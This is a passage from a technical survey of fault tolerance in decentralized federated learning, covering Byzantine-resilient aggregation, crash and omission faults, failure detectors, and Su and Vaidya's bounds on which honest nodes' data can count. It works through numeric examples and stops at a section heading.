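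El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, therefore combined reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean, which limits the effect of a false value sent to every neighbour. They assumed that messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive and that the nodes' data differ. Exact agreement is impossible for deterministic algorithms under such delays, so they pursued a weaker goal, that the honest nodes' models end up close to one another and to the honest average. Their method achieves this with n ≥ 3b + 1, and they proved that no method can with n ≤ 3b.

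El-Mhamdi and colleagues also offer a method without reliable broadcast, in which each node averages the set of received vectors that lie closest together. It requires n ≥ 6b + 1, so tolerating three Byzantine nodes takes nineteen nodes instead of ten, but it guarantees a tighter bound on the distance from the honest average and sends far fewer messages.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the slowdown on ten nodes with b = 1 and differing data. Compared with plain averaging, the method without reliable broadcast processed 4.8 times fewer updates per second for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million parameters. The method with reliable broadcast processed 49.5 times fewer, and 442 times fewer for one small model. They had not optimised the code, so these figures are better evidence of the difference between the two methods than of how slow either must be.

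### Agreeing on a common set of updates

Even with reliable broadcast, honest nodes may average different sets of values. If messages are slow, A may average the updates from A, B, C and E while D averages those from A, B, D and E. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) presents DFL-C, a system that prevents this. It is meant for groups of machines, such as robots or sensors, that might classify the same target differently if their models differed.

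Each round of DFL-C starts from a model that all honest nodes share. Every node trains it on local data and sends the resulting update by reliable broadcast. The nodes then vote on which updates to include, until all honest nodes have the same set of at least n − b updates. They combine these by the same fixed formula, so they finish the round in exact agreement on the new model, despite unlimited delays. Yuan and Ishii note that algorithms that make random choices can get around the impossibility result for deterministic algorithms, and the running time of DFL-C's agreement step is accordingly bounded only on average.

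The agreed set can still contain false updates. It has at least n − b members, of which at most b are Byzantine, and this is always less than half. But the Byzantine share can be larger than in the network as a whole, because the set may leave out slow honest nodes. With ten nodes and b = 3, for example, three of the set's seven members could be Byzantine.

DFL-C therefore weights the updates by trust scores. An update scores well if it is close to most of the others and if the node's updates have changed little over recent rounds. The new score counts for 20% and the node's earlier record for 80%. If the protocol catches a node equivocating, it gives that node zero weight for a set number of rounds. Nodes that send obviously wrong updates should score badly, but a node that always sends a slightly wrong update, close to the honest ones, could score well on both counts. Li and colleagues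 leave for future work the analysis of attackers who adapt to the scores.

The experiments also tested a version of the system without scores. When Byzantine nodes equivocated, both versions stayed close to the accuracy of training with a central server, so agreement alone was enough against this attack. When Byzantine nodes instead trained on wrong labels and sent the same result to everyone, the version without scores did clearly worse.

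Li and colleagues also compared DFL-C with BALANCE, a method in which each node decides for itself which neighbours' models to accept. They used ten nodes and pictures of clothing, divided very unevenly among the nodes, and the Byzantine nodes' data had wrong labels. DFL-C classified 68% of the pictures correctly. BALANCE averaged 55%, and its nodes ranged from 35% to 69%. The best BALANCE node did about as well as DFL-C, so the main benefit of a common model was that no node fell far behind. The comparison favours DFL-C somewhat, because its nodes use updates from the whole network, while each BALANCE node in the main experiments received models from only five neighbours. Even without Byzantine nodes, DFL-C led 69% to 63%.

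Agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and seconds to tens of seconds for the larger ResNet models. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with local training time, which is true for their Raspberry Pi computers, where training took one to four hours per round. But their machines with graphics processors trained for only 3 to 10 seconds, so agreement on a large model could take longer than training. The number of messages each node handles also grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a network ten times as large as the ones they tested, which had 4 to 13 nodes, would need about a hundred times as many messages per node.

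DFL-C also assumes that every node can communicate with every other. According to He and colleagues, secure broadcast is unavailable in sparse networks, where each node hears only its neighbours. Khan and colleagues show, however, that honest nodes can relay messages reliably if the connectivity is high enough. The honest nodes in He and colleagues' two groups, which are joined by one link, form a graph with a connectivity of only 1. To agree exactly despite one Byzantine node, a network needs a connectivity of 3 if nodes can send different values to different neighbours, and 2 if they cannot.

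## Nodes that crash or fall silent

A node that stops sending cannot give its neighbours conflicting values, but they still have to carry on without it. Researchers on fault tolerance rank failures by how much a faulty machine may do. The usual order runs from a machine that can only stop to one that can do anything:

| Fault class | Example in training | Why it includes the class above |
|---|---|---|
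| Crash | E's battery runs out at step 40, and E sends nothing from then on | |
| Omission | E keeps training, but its models for steps 12 and 31 never arrive | In a crash, every message after some point is missing |
| Timing | E's processor overheats, and its model for step 12 arrives during step 14 | A missing message is one with an infinite delay |
| Arbitrary (Byzantine) | E sends 100 instead of 0.8 | A node that may do anything may also send the right value late or never |

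Each class is a set of permitted behaviours, and each set includes the one above it. A method that tolerates omission faults therefore tolerates crashes. If no method can perform a task when nodes may crash, none can when a larger class of faults is permitted. The order depends only on what the neighbours receive. A crashed node and a node that keeps training with a dead transmitter belong to the same class, because the neighbours receive nothing from either.

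In *Atomic Broadcast*, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1985) designed a family of protocols for atomic broadcast, which delivers the same messages in the same order to every working machine. The protocols handle increasingly severe faults. The simplest tolerates only omissions, while the most sophisticated tolerates any fault but is more complex and takes more resources to run. The 1995 version also names a narrower class of Byzantine faults, those that message authentication can detect. In a training network, a digital signature would expose E if E altered B's model while relaying it, but not if E signed a false model of its own.

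Blanton (2026) notes in lecture slides on distributed systems that an omission fault, in which a node fails to send or receive a message, can look exactly like a message lost in the network. If the network loses one message from each node during a long run, and the analysis blames the sender each time, all n nodes count toward the fault bound b even though every computer works.

### Machines built to stop

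The definition of a crash leaves open whether anyone notices it. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a machine that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, gave such a fail-stop processor three properties:

- it halts instead of making an error that other processors could see
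- every other processor can detect that it has halted
- part of its storage survives the failure, and the other processors can read it

Suppose a memory error changes E's model from 1.0 to 100. A fail-stop E would halt before sending the 100, and A to D would learn that it had halted and could read the 1.0 from its storage. Schneider included the storage so that other processors could take over the halted one's work. Taking over E's work fits decentralized learning badly, because the neighbours would also need E's training data, which are supposed to stay with E.

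Schneider admits that most real processors don't even come close to this ideal, and that no finite amount of hardware can fully achieve it. To approximate it for up to k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program, and 2k + 1 processes on separate processors keep copies of the storage. With k = 1, this takes two copies of the program and three of the storage. If the programs disagree about what to write, the storage processes order them to halt. A faulty processor might send different requests to different storage processes, so the storage processes have to solve the Byzantine generals' problem by running an agreement protocol on each write. In stochastic gradient descent, the copies of the program would also have to draw the same random examples, or healthy processors would disagree.

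A fail-silent machine stops without notice. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales use the term for a server that halts without its clients knowing. The University of Porto's *Fault Tolerance* slides use it more broadly, for omissions as well as crashes, as long as the clients cannot tell what went wrong. An ordinary laptop or phone in a training network is at best fail-silent, so its neighbours have to infer a crash from missing messages.

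### Telling a dead node from a slow one

The usual method is a timeout. If A knows that every message arrives within five seconds and E's model has not arrived by then, E has failed to deliver it. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) assumes such a limit. It also leaves enough time in each step for nodes to confirm what they receive, so a sender notices when the recipient has dropped out.

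If message delays have no upper limit, no waiting time is long enough to distinguish a crashed node from a slow one. Suppose A stops waiting for E after T seconds. Up to that moment, A sees the same thing whether E has crashed or its message takes T + 1 seconds to arrive. A therefore wrongly excludes E if E is only slow, but if A keeps waiting and E has crashed, training halts forever.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one node may crash. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, attribute this to the difficulty of telling a crashed node from a slow one. They propose giving each node a failure detector that can make mistakes. It keeps a list of nodes it suspects have crashed and can later remove a node from the list. Completeness requires the detector to catch real crashes,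 and accuracy limits its false suspicions. A detector can trivially achieve completeness alone by suspecting every node, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

If a majority of nodes work, they can reach agreement provided that, from some time on, each crashed node is permanently suspected by at least one working node, and there is one working node that no other working node suspects. The failure detectors may keep making other mistakes.

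In the implementation that Chandra and Toueg sketch, every node regularly sends a message that it is alive. If E's message doesn't arrive before A's timeout, A suspects E. If the message then arrives, A stops suspecting E and lengthens the timeout. In many practical systems, the timeouts eventually become long enough to prevent false suspicions of at least one working node.

In Chandra and Toueg's agreement algorithms, a detector that constantly raises false alarms can keep the nodes from ever deciding, but cannot make two nodes decide differently. Nodes in decentralized training usually continue with whatever values they have instead of waiting for agreement, so a false suspicion changes the model at once. If A gives up on E too early and B does not, A averages four values and B averages five. Schneider warned of the same danger with timeouts, since two processors without synchronized clocks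 may disagree about whether a third has halted. Isis, an older system that Chandra and Toueg describe, removed such disagreements by forcing any wrongly suspected process to crash. In training, that would discard a healthy node's data.

### Three crashes of node E

Yang and colleagues contrast crash faults and Byzantine faults, the two ends of the order. A node with a crash fault works as intended until it crashes and then stops interacting with the others, whereas a Byzantine node can inject false information. A crash therefore removes information but never adds false information. If nodes only average the values they have received, crashes cannot take the result outside the range of the starting values. In the example, that range is 0.8 to 1.2, and one false value of 100 took the average to 20.84.

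Even so, the result depends on when E crashes and how its neighbours react. The table uses plain averaging without gradient steps:

| What happens | A and B after one step | C and D after one step | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E crashes before sending anything | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| E crashes after sending to A and B only | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.025 |
| E crashes after the first step, and the others keep using its 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

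If E crashes before sending anything, the other four nodes average their own values and agree on 4.2/4 = 1.05. This is the best model for their own data, but it is 0.05 too high if the goal still includes E's data, which were good.

If E crashes halfway through sending, A and B average five values and C and D average four. E has not equivocated, since it sent only its true value, but its neighbours now disagree. The disagreement is small because each neighbour's average can only include the 0.8 or leave it out. In a fully connected network, the next step removes the disagreement, and all four nodes move to 1.025. E's data then influence the result about half as much as they would have without the crash.

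The third crash does the most damage. The neighbours store E's last message and keep averaging it in, so their models drift from 1.0 towards 0.8, as they did with the "lazy" node that kept repeating its starting value. This time no node sends anything false, and A to D follow their rule exactly. The bias is permanent because the rule keeps reusing E's old message.

Gradient steps only partly offset the drift. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the average of the four surviving models settles at 0.883, two thirds of the way from 1.05 to 0.8. If the step size shrinks towards zero, the surviving nodes' own data influence the models less and less, and the models end at 0.8.

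A crash can also do harm when a node's message is useful only in combination with another node's message. Some methods protect privacy by having pairs of nodes add random numbers that cancel out. Suppose A adds 5 to its value and E subtracts 5, so that A sends 6.0 and E should send −4.2. The five messages still add up to 5.0, so they average 1.0. If E crashes before sending, the other four average 9.2/4 = 2.3, far outside the range of the true values, although every node followed the protocol up to the crash. Sabater and colleagues designed the INCA protocol to reduce this error. Each node cancels its own noise over many steps and adds its private value gradually, so the noise can be smaller, and less of it remains if a node drops out. In their experiments, the leftover noise was smaller than with earlier methods.

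### What lost nodes cost in real training

In *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning*, Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues (2025) measured the damage when a node and its data disappear for good. They trained simple classifiers (logistic regression) on three fully connected nodes. In each round, two randomly chosen pairs of nodes exchanged models. One random node vanished at round 5, and training ran for up to 200 rounds. They repeated each experiment ten times with different test data.

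Two of their training methods handle neighbours differently. In DFedAvgM, a node averages its neighbours' latest models and then trains on its own data. In DJAM, each node keeps its own model but pays a penalty for being far from the latest models of its neighbours. The table gives the share of test wines that the nodes classified correctly:

| Method and data | No node lost | Keep the lost node's last model | Forget the lost node | Replace it with a reconstruction |
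|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFedAvgM, similar data | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| DFedAvgM, separate classes | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| DJAM, similar data | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| DJAM, separate classes | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With DFedAvgM, losing one of the three nodes hardly mattered when all had similar data, because the other two had much the same examples. When each node held its own classes, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.55. The wine data have three classes, so losing a node meant losing all the examples of one class. A model that cannot recognise that class can classify only about two thirds of the wines correctly. Losing one node would usually matter less in a larger network, unless that node held the only examples of a class.

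The DJAM results show that a frozen model can harm real training. Even with similar data, accuracy was 0.53 when the lost node's last model was kept and 0.80 when it was forgotten. The model dated from round 5, when it had barely learned anything, and the penalty kept pulling the others towards it. Across DJAM and a third method, FSR, forgetting the node did better in 15 of 18 comparisons. With DFedAvgM, the two strategies gave identical figures in all nine comparisons, including the spread between repetitions. Averaging in a frozen model should have changed the results somewhat, so the model may never have been included. These results are therefore weak evidence that frozen models are harmless in DFedAvgM.

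The reconstruction in the last column starts from the lost node's final model. Stępka and colleagues search for artificial data on which that model would be nearly finished training, then let a virtual node train on them in place of the lost one. With DFedAvgM and separate classes, this raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.82. A virtual node with random data reached only 0.63, so the reconstructed data evidently carried useful information. With DJAM, random data did as well as the reconstruction (0.65 against 0.64). The success with DFedAvgM is also a privacy problem, because neighbours can recover some of a node's private data from the models it sent. Reconstructed images of handwritten digits looked like blurred digits.

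*Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection* (Akkinepally, Piduguralla and colleagues, 2025) tested crashes in a larger network, with up to twelve nodes on up to three machines. Every node can communicate with every other, nodes work at their own pace, and messages may be late. According to the abstract, the method tolerates lost messages, but the formal model assumes that no message is lost, corrupted or duplicated. Nodes may crash or disconnect and may rejoin later, but they never send anything false.

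Each node trains its model, sends it to the others and waits for a fixed time. It then marks any node it has not heard from as crashed and averages the models that arrived. If a message from a "crashed" node arrives later, the receiver uses it in the current round and marks the sender as alive again.

The task was to classify small colour photographs, which were divided unevenly among the nodes. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of crashed nodes rose from 0 to 11 out of 12. When a third of the nodes crashed at intervals during the run, the network was about as accurate as a smaller one without crashes. For example, twelve nodes with four crashes performed about as well as eight nodes with none. The crashes therefore did little harm beyond removing those nodes' contribution, which was small. In separate tests without crashes, accuracy was 67.5% with ten nodes and 66.9% with eight,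 though it fell to 59.8% with two.

When all nodes but one crashed, the survivor did much worse than a full network but better than the 26% average for nodes that trained alone from the start. Before crashing, the other nodes had sent it true models, which it had averaged into its own.

A node that has finished training also falls silent, and its neighbours could mistake this for a crash, so Akkinepally and colleagues have each node announce when it stops. A node may make this announcement only after several rounds in which it has detected no crash and its model has barely changed. Every node that receives the announcement passes it on with its own final model and stops too. This works when nodes can only crash, because every announcement is then true, but a single Byzantine node could send a false announcement in the first round and end training across the whole network. Akkinepally and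 colleagues leave Byzantine faults for future work.

Allowing nodes to rejoin also goes beyond strict crash faults, since a crashed process in Chandra and Toueg's model never recovers. Blanton describes restarts with "amnesia", in which a process begins again from its initial state. Suppose all five nodes hold 1.0 when E restarts and sends its starting value of 0.8. The others move to 0.96 because E's starting value now counts twice. E should have sent 1.0, so it is Byzantine under Yang and Bajwa's Definition 1, even though it only lost power briefly.

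### Is a silent node Byzantine?

Taken literally, Definition 1 does not cover silence in either its rule clause or its message clause. A crashed node applies no function and broadcasts no value, so neither clause makes it Byzantine. The same is true of a node that trains correctly but withholds its messages. One could count doing nothing as a wrong function that leaves the model unchanged, but that would make any node with a flat battery Byzantine and remove the contrast that Yang and colleagues draw between crashed and Byzantine nodes.

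Under the threat model, a Byzantine node may do anything, including sending nothing or sending its model to only some of its neighbours. A method said to tolerate b Byzantine nodes must therefore still work when up to b nodes fall silent, even though silence alone does not make a node Byzantine.

Timeouts designed for crashes offer little protection against deliberate silence. E could send every "alive" message on time but never send a model, and a detector like the one Chandra and Toueg sketch would classify it as alive. E could also send each message slightly late. Its neighbours would then remove it from their lists of suspected nodes each time and extend their timeouts, so training would keep getting slower.

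A method therefore has to specify what a node does when a model is missing. If E is silent from the start, the other four have several options:

- **Leave it out.** They divide by four instead of five and all get 1.05.
- **Count it as zero.** They get 4.2/5 = 0.84, then 0.672, and shrink towards zero. Blanchard and colleagues used zeros for missing gradients, where a zero means "no change". For missing models, the same convention destroys the result.
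- **Use their own value instead.** A gets 1.04, B 1.06, C 1.02 and D 1.08. The average stays at 1.05, and they converge to it over the next steps.
- **Use the last value received.** This option is available only if E has sent something before, and leads to the drift towards 0.8.

With the trimmed mean, the right response to a missing message depends on whether delays have a limit. Let b = 1, and suppose that A receives 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 but nothing from E. If every message from a working node must arrive in time, E is faulty. Since at most one node is faulty, the other three values are sound, and A can average them all with its own. If messages may take arbitrarily long, E may only be slow and one of the three values may be false, so A has to drop the 0.9 and the 1.2. Here both choices happen to give 1.05, but if a faulty node had sent 100 instead of the 1.2, only trimming would keep it out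 of A's average. If a second neighbour were also late, trimming would remove both remaining values and leave A with only its own for that step.

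## The best achievable result under crash faults and under Byzantine faults

When a node leaves out a missing value or drops a suspicious one, it also changes whose data shape the final model. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) began a series of reports on how close the honest nodes can still come to the best shared model. In the basic setting, all nodes can reach each other, messages arrive on time, and n is at least 3b + 1. The model is a single number, and every node's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

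An example for both crash and Byzantine faults has seven nodes with squared losses and b = 2. Each node is named after the value that minimizes its loss. Nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are honest. Nodes 10 and 20 are faulty, although their data are sound. The average of all seven losses is minimized at 45/7, or about 6.43, and the average of the five honest losses is minimized at 3.

### Why the exact goal is out of reach

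The original goal is to minimise the average of all n losses, but crashes rule this out. If node 20 crashes before it sends anything, the other nodes can't know whether its loss was lowest at 20 or at −20. Su and Vaidya (2018), in *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Optimization (Part IV)*, add that a Byzantine node can lie about its loss, so including that loss in the goal would let the node bias the result.

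Su and Vaidya proved that if one node may be Byzantine, no method can guarantee minimising even the average of the honest nodes' losses. In the proof for four nodes, one node's loss is lowest at −1, two are lowest at 0 and one is lowest at 1, and all four nodes send exactly what the algorithm requires for these losses. If the node at 1 is faulty, the honest average is lowest at −1/3. If the node at −1 is faulty, it is lowest at 1/3. The two nodes at 0 are honest in both cases and receive the same messages, so they must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case.

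The faulty node in this proof follows the algorithm, so it would count as honest under Yang and Bajwa's Definition 1. To fix this, suppose that the node's own data put its minimum at 5, and that it computes with the other loss instead. It then breaks the update rule, but its messages are the same as before, so the proof still works.

### Crashes: every honest loss counts in full

For crashes, Su and Vaidya (2018), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization—Part III*, settle for a model that minimises

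(sum of f_i(w) over the honest nodes) + (sum of α_i · f_i(w) over the crashed nodes)

where each α_i lies between 0 and 1. Every honest loss has full weight. A crashed node's loss may count in full, in part or not at all, depending on when the node crashed.

Their Algorithm 1 achieves this. At each step, node j does the following:

1. It sends its model w_j to all nodes, including itself.
2. For every model it receives, it computes the gradient of its own loss at that model and returns the result to the sender.
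3. It averages the gradients that came back and moves w_j against this average, by the step size ρ(t). Call the result s_j.
4. It sends s_j to all nodes.
5. It takes the average of all the s values it received as its new model.

Node j takes a plain average, dividing by the number of messages that arrived. It doesn't sort, compare or discard any values, because crashed nodes send nothing false. A single Byzantine node would make any plain average fail.

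Crashes mid-step can make two nodes average different sets of values, but the sets differ by at most b members. The gap between the highest and lowest models therefore shrinks to at most b/(n − b) of its previous size, plus an error proportional to the step size. In the seven-node network, this factor is 2/5. Since the step sizes shrink towards zero, the nodes end up agreeing.

Algorithm 1 requires a lot of computation because each node computes a gradient for every other node's model. In Algorithm 2 of the same report, each node computes only its own gradient and sends it with its model. The receivers apply the gradient steps and average the results, and the guarantee is the same.

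In the example, the guarantee allows any output from 3, where the crashed nodes have no weight, to 6.43, where they have full weight. (The theorem assumes gradients of limited size, which squared losses don't have. Losses that are squared up to a distance of 20 from the minimum and straight beyond it would qualify and give the same numbers.)

Suppose the step size is 1/t at step t, and nodes 10 and 20 both crash after step 100. The shared model is at 6.43 when they crash. It falls to 4.71 by step 200, as if each crashed node had a weight of 5/12, and to 3.34 by step 1,000. If the run never stops, the model tends to 3, because every gradient after the crashes comes from an honest node. The partial weights thus describe a run that stops before the crashed nodes' influence has faded.

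The same weights can be applied to the crashes of node E in the five-node network. When E crashed after reaching only two neighbours, the final value of 1.025 corresponds to a weight of 4/9 for E's data. When the neighbours kept reusing E's last message, their values drifted to 0.8, which no weight between 0 and 1 can produce, since even full weight gives 1.0. Algorithm 1 avoids this drift by averaging only messages from the current step.

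### Byzantine faults: some honest losses may not count

Under Byzantine faults, the output minimises a weighted sum of the honest losses alone. The weights α_i are at least zero and add up to one, but they may be unequal. Su and Vaidya guarantee that at least h − b honest nodes have a weight of at least

1/(2(h − b))

The other honest nodes, up to b of them, may have no weight. In the example, h − b is 3, so three of the five honest nodes each have a weight of at least 1/6.

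Algorithm 3, which gives this guarantee, screens differently from Algorithm 2. Each node takes the trimmed mean of the models it received. It trims the gradients in the same way, but then uses the midpoint between the largest and smallest that remain.

The factor of 2 in the guarantee comes from this midpoint. Suppose that an honest gradient g survives the trimming and lies below the midpoint. The largest surviving gradient and the b gradients dropped above it make b + 1 values, so at least one of them is honest. That honest gradient is at least as far above the midpoint as g is below it, so the midpoint is a weighted average of the two in which g has a weight of at least one half. If a Byzantine gradient survives, the trimming has removed an honest gradient at each end in its place, and a similar argument gives one of these the missing share. In total, h − b honest nodes each get at least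 half of an equal share.

No algorithm can guarantee weight to more than h − b honest nodes. Su and Vaidya prove this by again using two cases that look alike. With seven nodes and b = 2, suppose the nodes' losses are lowest at 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6 and 7, and all nodes behave correctly for these losses.

- If the nodes at 6 and 7 are faulty, all honest minima lie between 1 and 3, so the output must too.
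- If the nodes at 1 and 2 are faulty, the output must lie between 3 and 7.

The three nodes at 3 can't tell these cases apart, so they have to output 3 in both. In the first case, the honest nodes' individual losses are lowest at 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. A weighted sum of these losses is lowest at 3 only if the nodes at 1 and 2 have zero weight, which leaves h − b = 3 nodes with positive weight.

The guaranteed weight is less settled than the number of nodes that receive it. For several algorithms in the first report, Su and Vaidya also proved a minimum weight of 1/n, which is larger when h − b is more than half of n. With 100 honest nodes and b = 5, it raises the guaranteed weight from 1/190 to 1/100.

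That report also describes a less demanding method, in which each node trains alone and sends its best model once. Each node takes the median of the models it receives, and the nodes then run an agreement protocol on these medians. In the seven-node example, this method guarantees only two honest nodes a weight of at least 1/10.

### Whose data are lost

The ends of the two ranges in the seven-node example come from these weights, scaled to add up to one:

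| Case | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 10 | Node 20 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, lowest | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash, highest | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 6.43 |
| Byzantine, lowest | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Byzantine, highest | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Under crashes, only the crashed nodes' data can be lost. The honest nodes always count equally, and the range from 3 to 6.43 reflects how much of the data from nodes 10 and 20 the model retains. Losing that data can still be serious if a crashed node held the only examples of a class, as in the wine experiments.

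Under Byzantine faults, honest nodes can lose their influence. The range from 1.5 to 4.5 extends to both sides of the honest optimum of 3 because the attackers can favour either the low or the high honest nodes. The range excludes 6.43, the best model for all seven nodes.

The Byzantine range is slightly narrower here, but only because nodes 10 and 20 have such unusual data. If their losses had been lowest at 3, the crash range would shrink to the single value 3, while the Byzantine range would stay at 1.5 to 4.5, because a Byzantine node can claim any loss, whatever its real data.

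In this example, Algorithm 3 does somewhat better than the guarantee. If both Byzantine nodes always send huge positive gradients, every honest node drops these along with the gradients of nodes 4 and 5. The midpoint of the other three gradients is w − 2, so the model settles at 2. Huge negative gradients would take it to 4, and the Byzantine nodes can't push it below 2 or above 4. But they can switch between positive and negative gradients from time to time, so the honest nodes may agree with one another without ever settling on a final model.

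On data like these, screening for two Byzantine nodes loses some accuracy in every run, even when no node attacks. If nodes 10 and 20 behave correctly throughout, Algorithm 3 still drops their gradients, along with those of nodes 1 and 2, and the model settles at 4 instead of the 6.43 that plain averaging would have found. Algorithm 1, by contrast, finds the exact optimum if no node crashes.

### When slow nodes look like crashed ones

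The crash guarantee depends on messages arriving on time. In Su and Vaidya's version for unlimited delays, each node continues as soon as it has n − b messages, counting its own, because the other b nodes may have crashed.

Suppose all seven nodes are healthy but messages from nodes 1 and 2 always arrive last. The other five nodes never use those messages, so the shared model tends to (3 + 4 + 5 + 10 + 20)/5 = 8.4 instead of 6.43. Full weight for every honest node therefore cannot be guaranteed, because a node can lose its influence just by being slow. The remaining guarantee is a weight of at least 1/n for at least n − b nodes, some of which may later crash. As under Byzantine faults, only h − b honest nodes are then sure to have their data count.

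Su and Vaidya expect, but do not prove, that a modified Algorithm 3 could still guarantee weight to h − 2b honest nodes when nodes may be Byzantine and messages may also be late. In the seven-node example, that would be just one honest node.

### When the honest losses overlap

These limits hold for methods that must work for every possible set of losses. The honest nodes can reach the exact goal if the nodes' data overlap enough. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, call the necessary overlap 2t-redundancy, where t is their symbol for b. Any n − 2b nodes must have at least one model that minimises all their losses at once, and the set of such models must be the same for every choice of n − 2b nodes. They proved that, for convex differentiable losses, a method can always find the best model for the honest nodes if and only if this condition holds. This requires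 n > 2b with a trusted server and n > 3b without one.

If every loss has a single lowest point, the condition means all these points coincide. Each node could then find the best model without exchanging messages. Redundancy is more useful when a single node's data leave the model partly undetermined.

Take four nodes with b = 1 and a model of two numbers, p and q. Each node has data that fix one equation:

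- A: p = 1
- B: q = 2
- C: p + q = 3
- D: p − q = −1

Each loss is the squared error in the node's own equation, so it is lowest at every point on a line. All four lines cross at (1, 2), and any two of them determine this point. Since n − 2b = 2, the condition holds.

Now suppose that D is Byzantine and claims that p − q = 1. Gupta and Vaidya's method looks for a group of n − b nodes, here three, in which the same model is best for every subgroup of n − 2b, here every pair. In the group of A, B and C, (1, 2) is best for every pair. Groups that include D fail, because D's false line meets A's at (1, 0), B's at (3, 2) and C's at (2, 1). The method returns (1, 2), the exact optimum. One Byzantine node can't make it return a wrong model in this network, because any group of three contains at least two honest nodes, which are enough to determine the answer.

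If C had the same equation as A, p = 1, the condition would fail, because neither A's equation nor C's would involve q. D could then report q = 5. The equations from A, B and C would give (1, 2), those from A, C and D would give (1, 5), and nobody could tell whether B or D had sent a false equation.

Real data will rarely meet the condition exactly. With a little measurement error in each equation, the four lines no longer cross at one point. A very large model might fit every node's examples perfectly, which would give the losses a common minimum, but the condition also requires that the data from any n − 2b nodes rule out every model that the remaining nodes' data rule out.

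Another way to get redundancy is to copy the data. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*, spread each loss over several nodes, as an error-correcting code spreads a message over extra symbols. They note that a crash resembles an erased symbol and a Byzantine fault resembles a wrong one. With simple copies, b + 1 nodes must hold each loss to survive b crashes, so that at least one copy always remains. Surviving b Byzantine nodes takes 2b + 1 copies, so that the true ones form a majority. Copying restores the original goal, including the data that a faulty node should have contributed, but it isn't an option for hospitals or phones whose data must not leave them.

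### Larger models without redundancy

Su and Vaidya's guarantees cover models with one parameter, and according to Gupta and Vaidya, Su and Vaidya's algorithms do not extend easily to larger models. For larger models without redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya give a weaker guarantee if no loss is ever negative. The output is a model at which some h − b honest nodes have a total loss no higher than the lowest total loss achievable by all h honest nodes together.

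The method computes the minimum total loss for every group of n − b nodes and picks the group whose minimum is smallest. Byzantine nodes can get into this group only by reporting losses that fit well with those of its honest members.

In the seven-node example, with f_i(w) = ½(w − v_i)², the five honest losses have their smallest total, 5, at w = 3. The promise therefore allows any output at which three honest nodes have a total loss of at most 5, which is any value from 0.37 to 5.63. This range is wider than the 1.5 to 4.5 for Algorithm 3 and includes values outside the range of the honest minima.

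The method also requires each node to reveal its entire loss function, which in machine learning can mean revealing its data. The number of groups grows quickly, from 21 in the seven-node network to more than 14 million with 30 nodes and b = 9.

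## Random noise, stale updates and silent computing errors

Su and Vaidya's guarantees assume that an honest node computes its gradient exactly and that its messages arrive unaltered. In practice, nearly every value in a training run is slightly wrong. Some of these errors largely cancel when nodes average their values, but others keep pushing the model in the same direction.

### Benign noise

Benign noise is random error with bounded variance and no harmful intent. Much of it comes from sampling. Node E has two examples, 0.3 and 1.3, and draws one at random at each step, so its target is 0.5 too low or too high each time but right on average. Quantization, which shortens numbers to save bits, adds rounding errors. Some nodes add random numbers to protect their data, and interference on a radio link can change a value in transit.

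Suppose that n values have independent errors, each with mean zero and variance σ². The variance of their sum is nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The error in the average therefore has variance

nσ²/n² = σ²/n

If each of the five nodes' values has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean typically moves by only 0.1/√5, or about 0.045. With a hundred nodes, it would move by 0.01.

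Averaging over more nodes does not shrink a fixed bias. If every value is 0.1 too high, so is the mean. Even one node's bias accumulates over repeated steps. Suppose all five nodes hold 1.0, and E then adds 0.1 to its result at every step before storing and sending it. With plain averaging, the shared value rises by 0.02 per step and reaches 2.0 after 50 steps. Noise on all five values also builds up, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel. After 50 steps, the noise has typically moved the shared value by 0.045 × √50, or about 0.32.

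Rounding can produce either kind of error. A node that rounds 0.96 to the nearest tenth always sends 1.0, a fixed error of 0.04. If it instead sends 1.0 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, its messages are correct on average.

Sampling and prescribed privacy noise are part of a node's rule, so they don't make the node Byzantine under Yang and Bajwa's Definition 1. Channel noise doesn't either, because it arises after the node sends its value. But it can make an honest node appear to equivocate. If node E sends 1.0 to everyone, node A may receive 1.02 and node B 0.97.

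Noise inside the sender's own transmitter is a harder case, because the node then broadcasts something other than the intended value. Under a literal reading of Definition 1, every node with a slightly noisy transmitter would be Byzantine. All n nodes might then count toward the fault bound b, and no method could tolerate that many. An analysis can avoid this by including the noise in its model of an honest node.

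### Errors that hide in the honest spread

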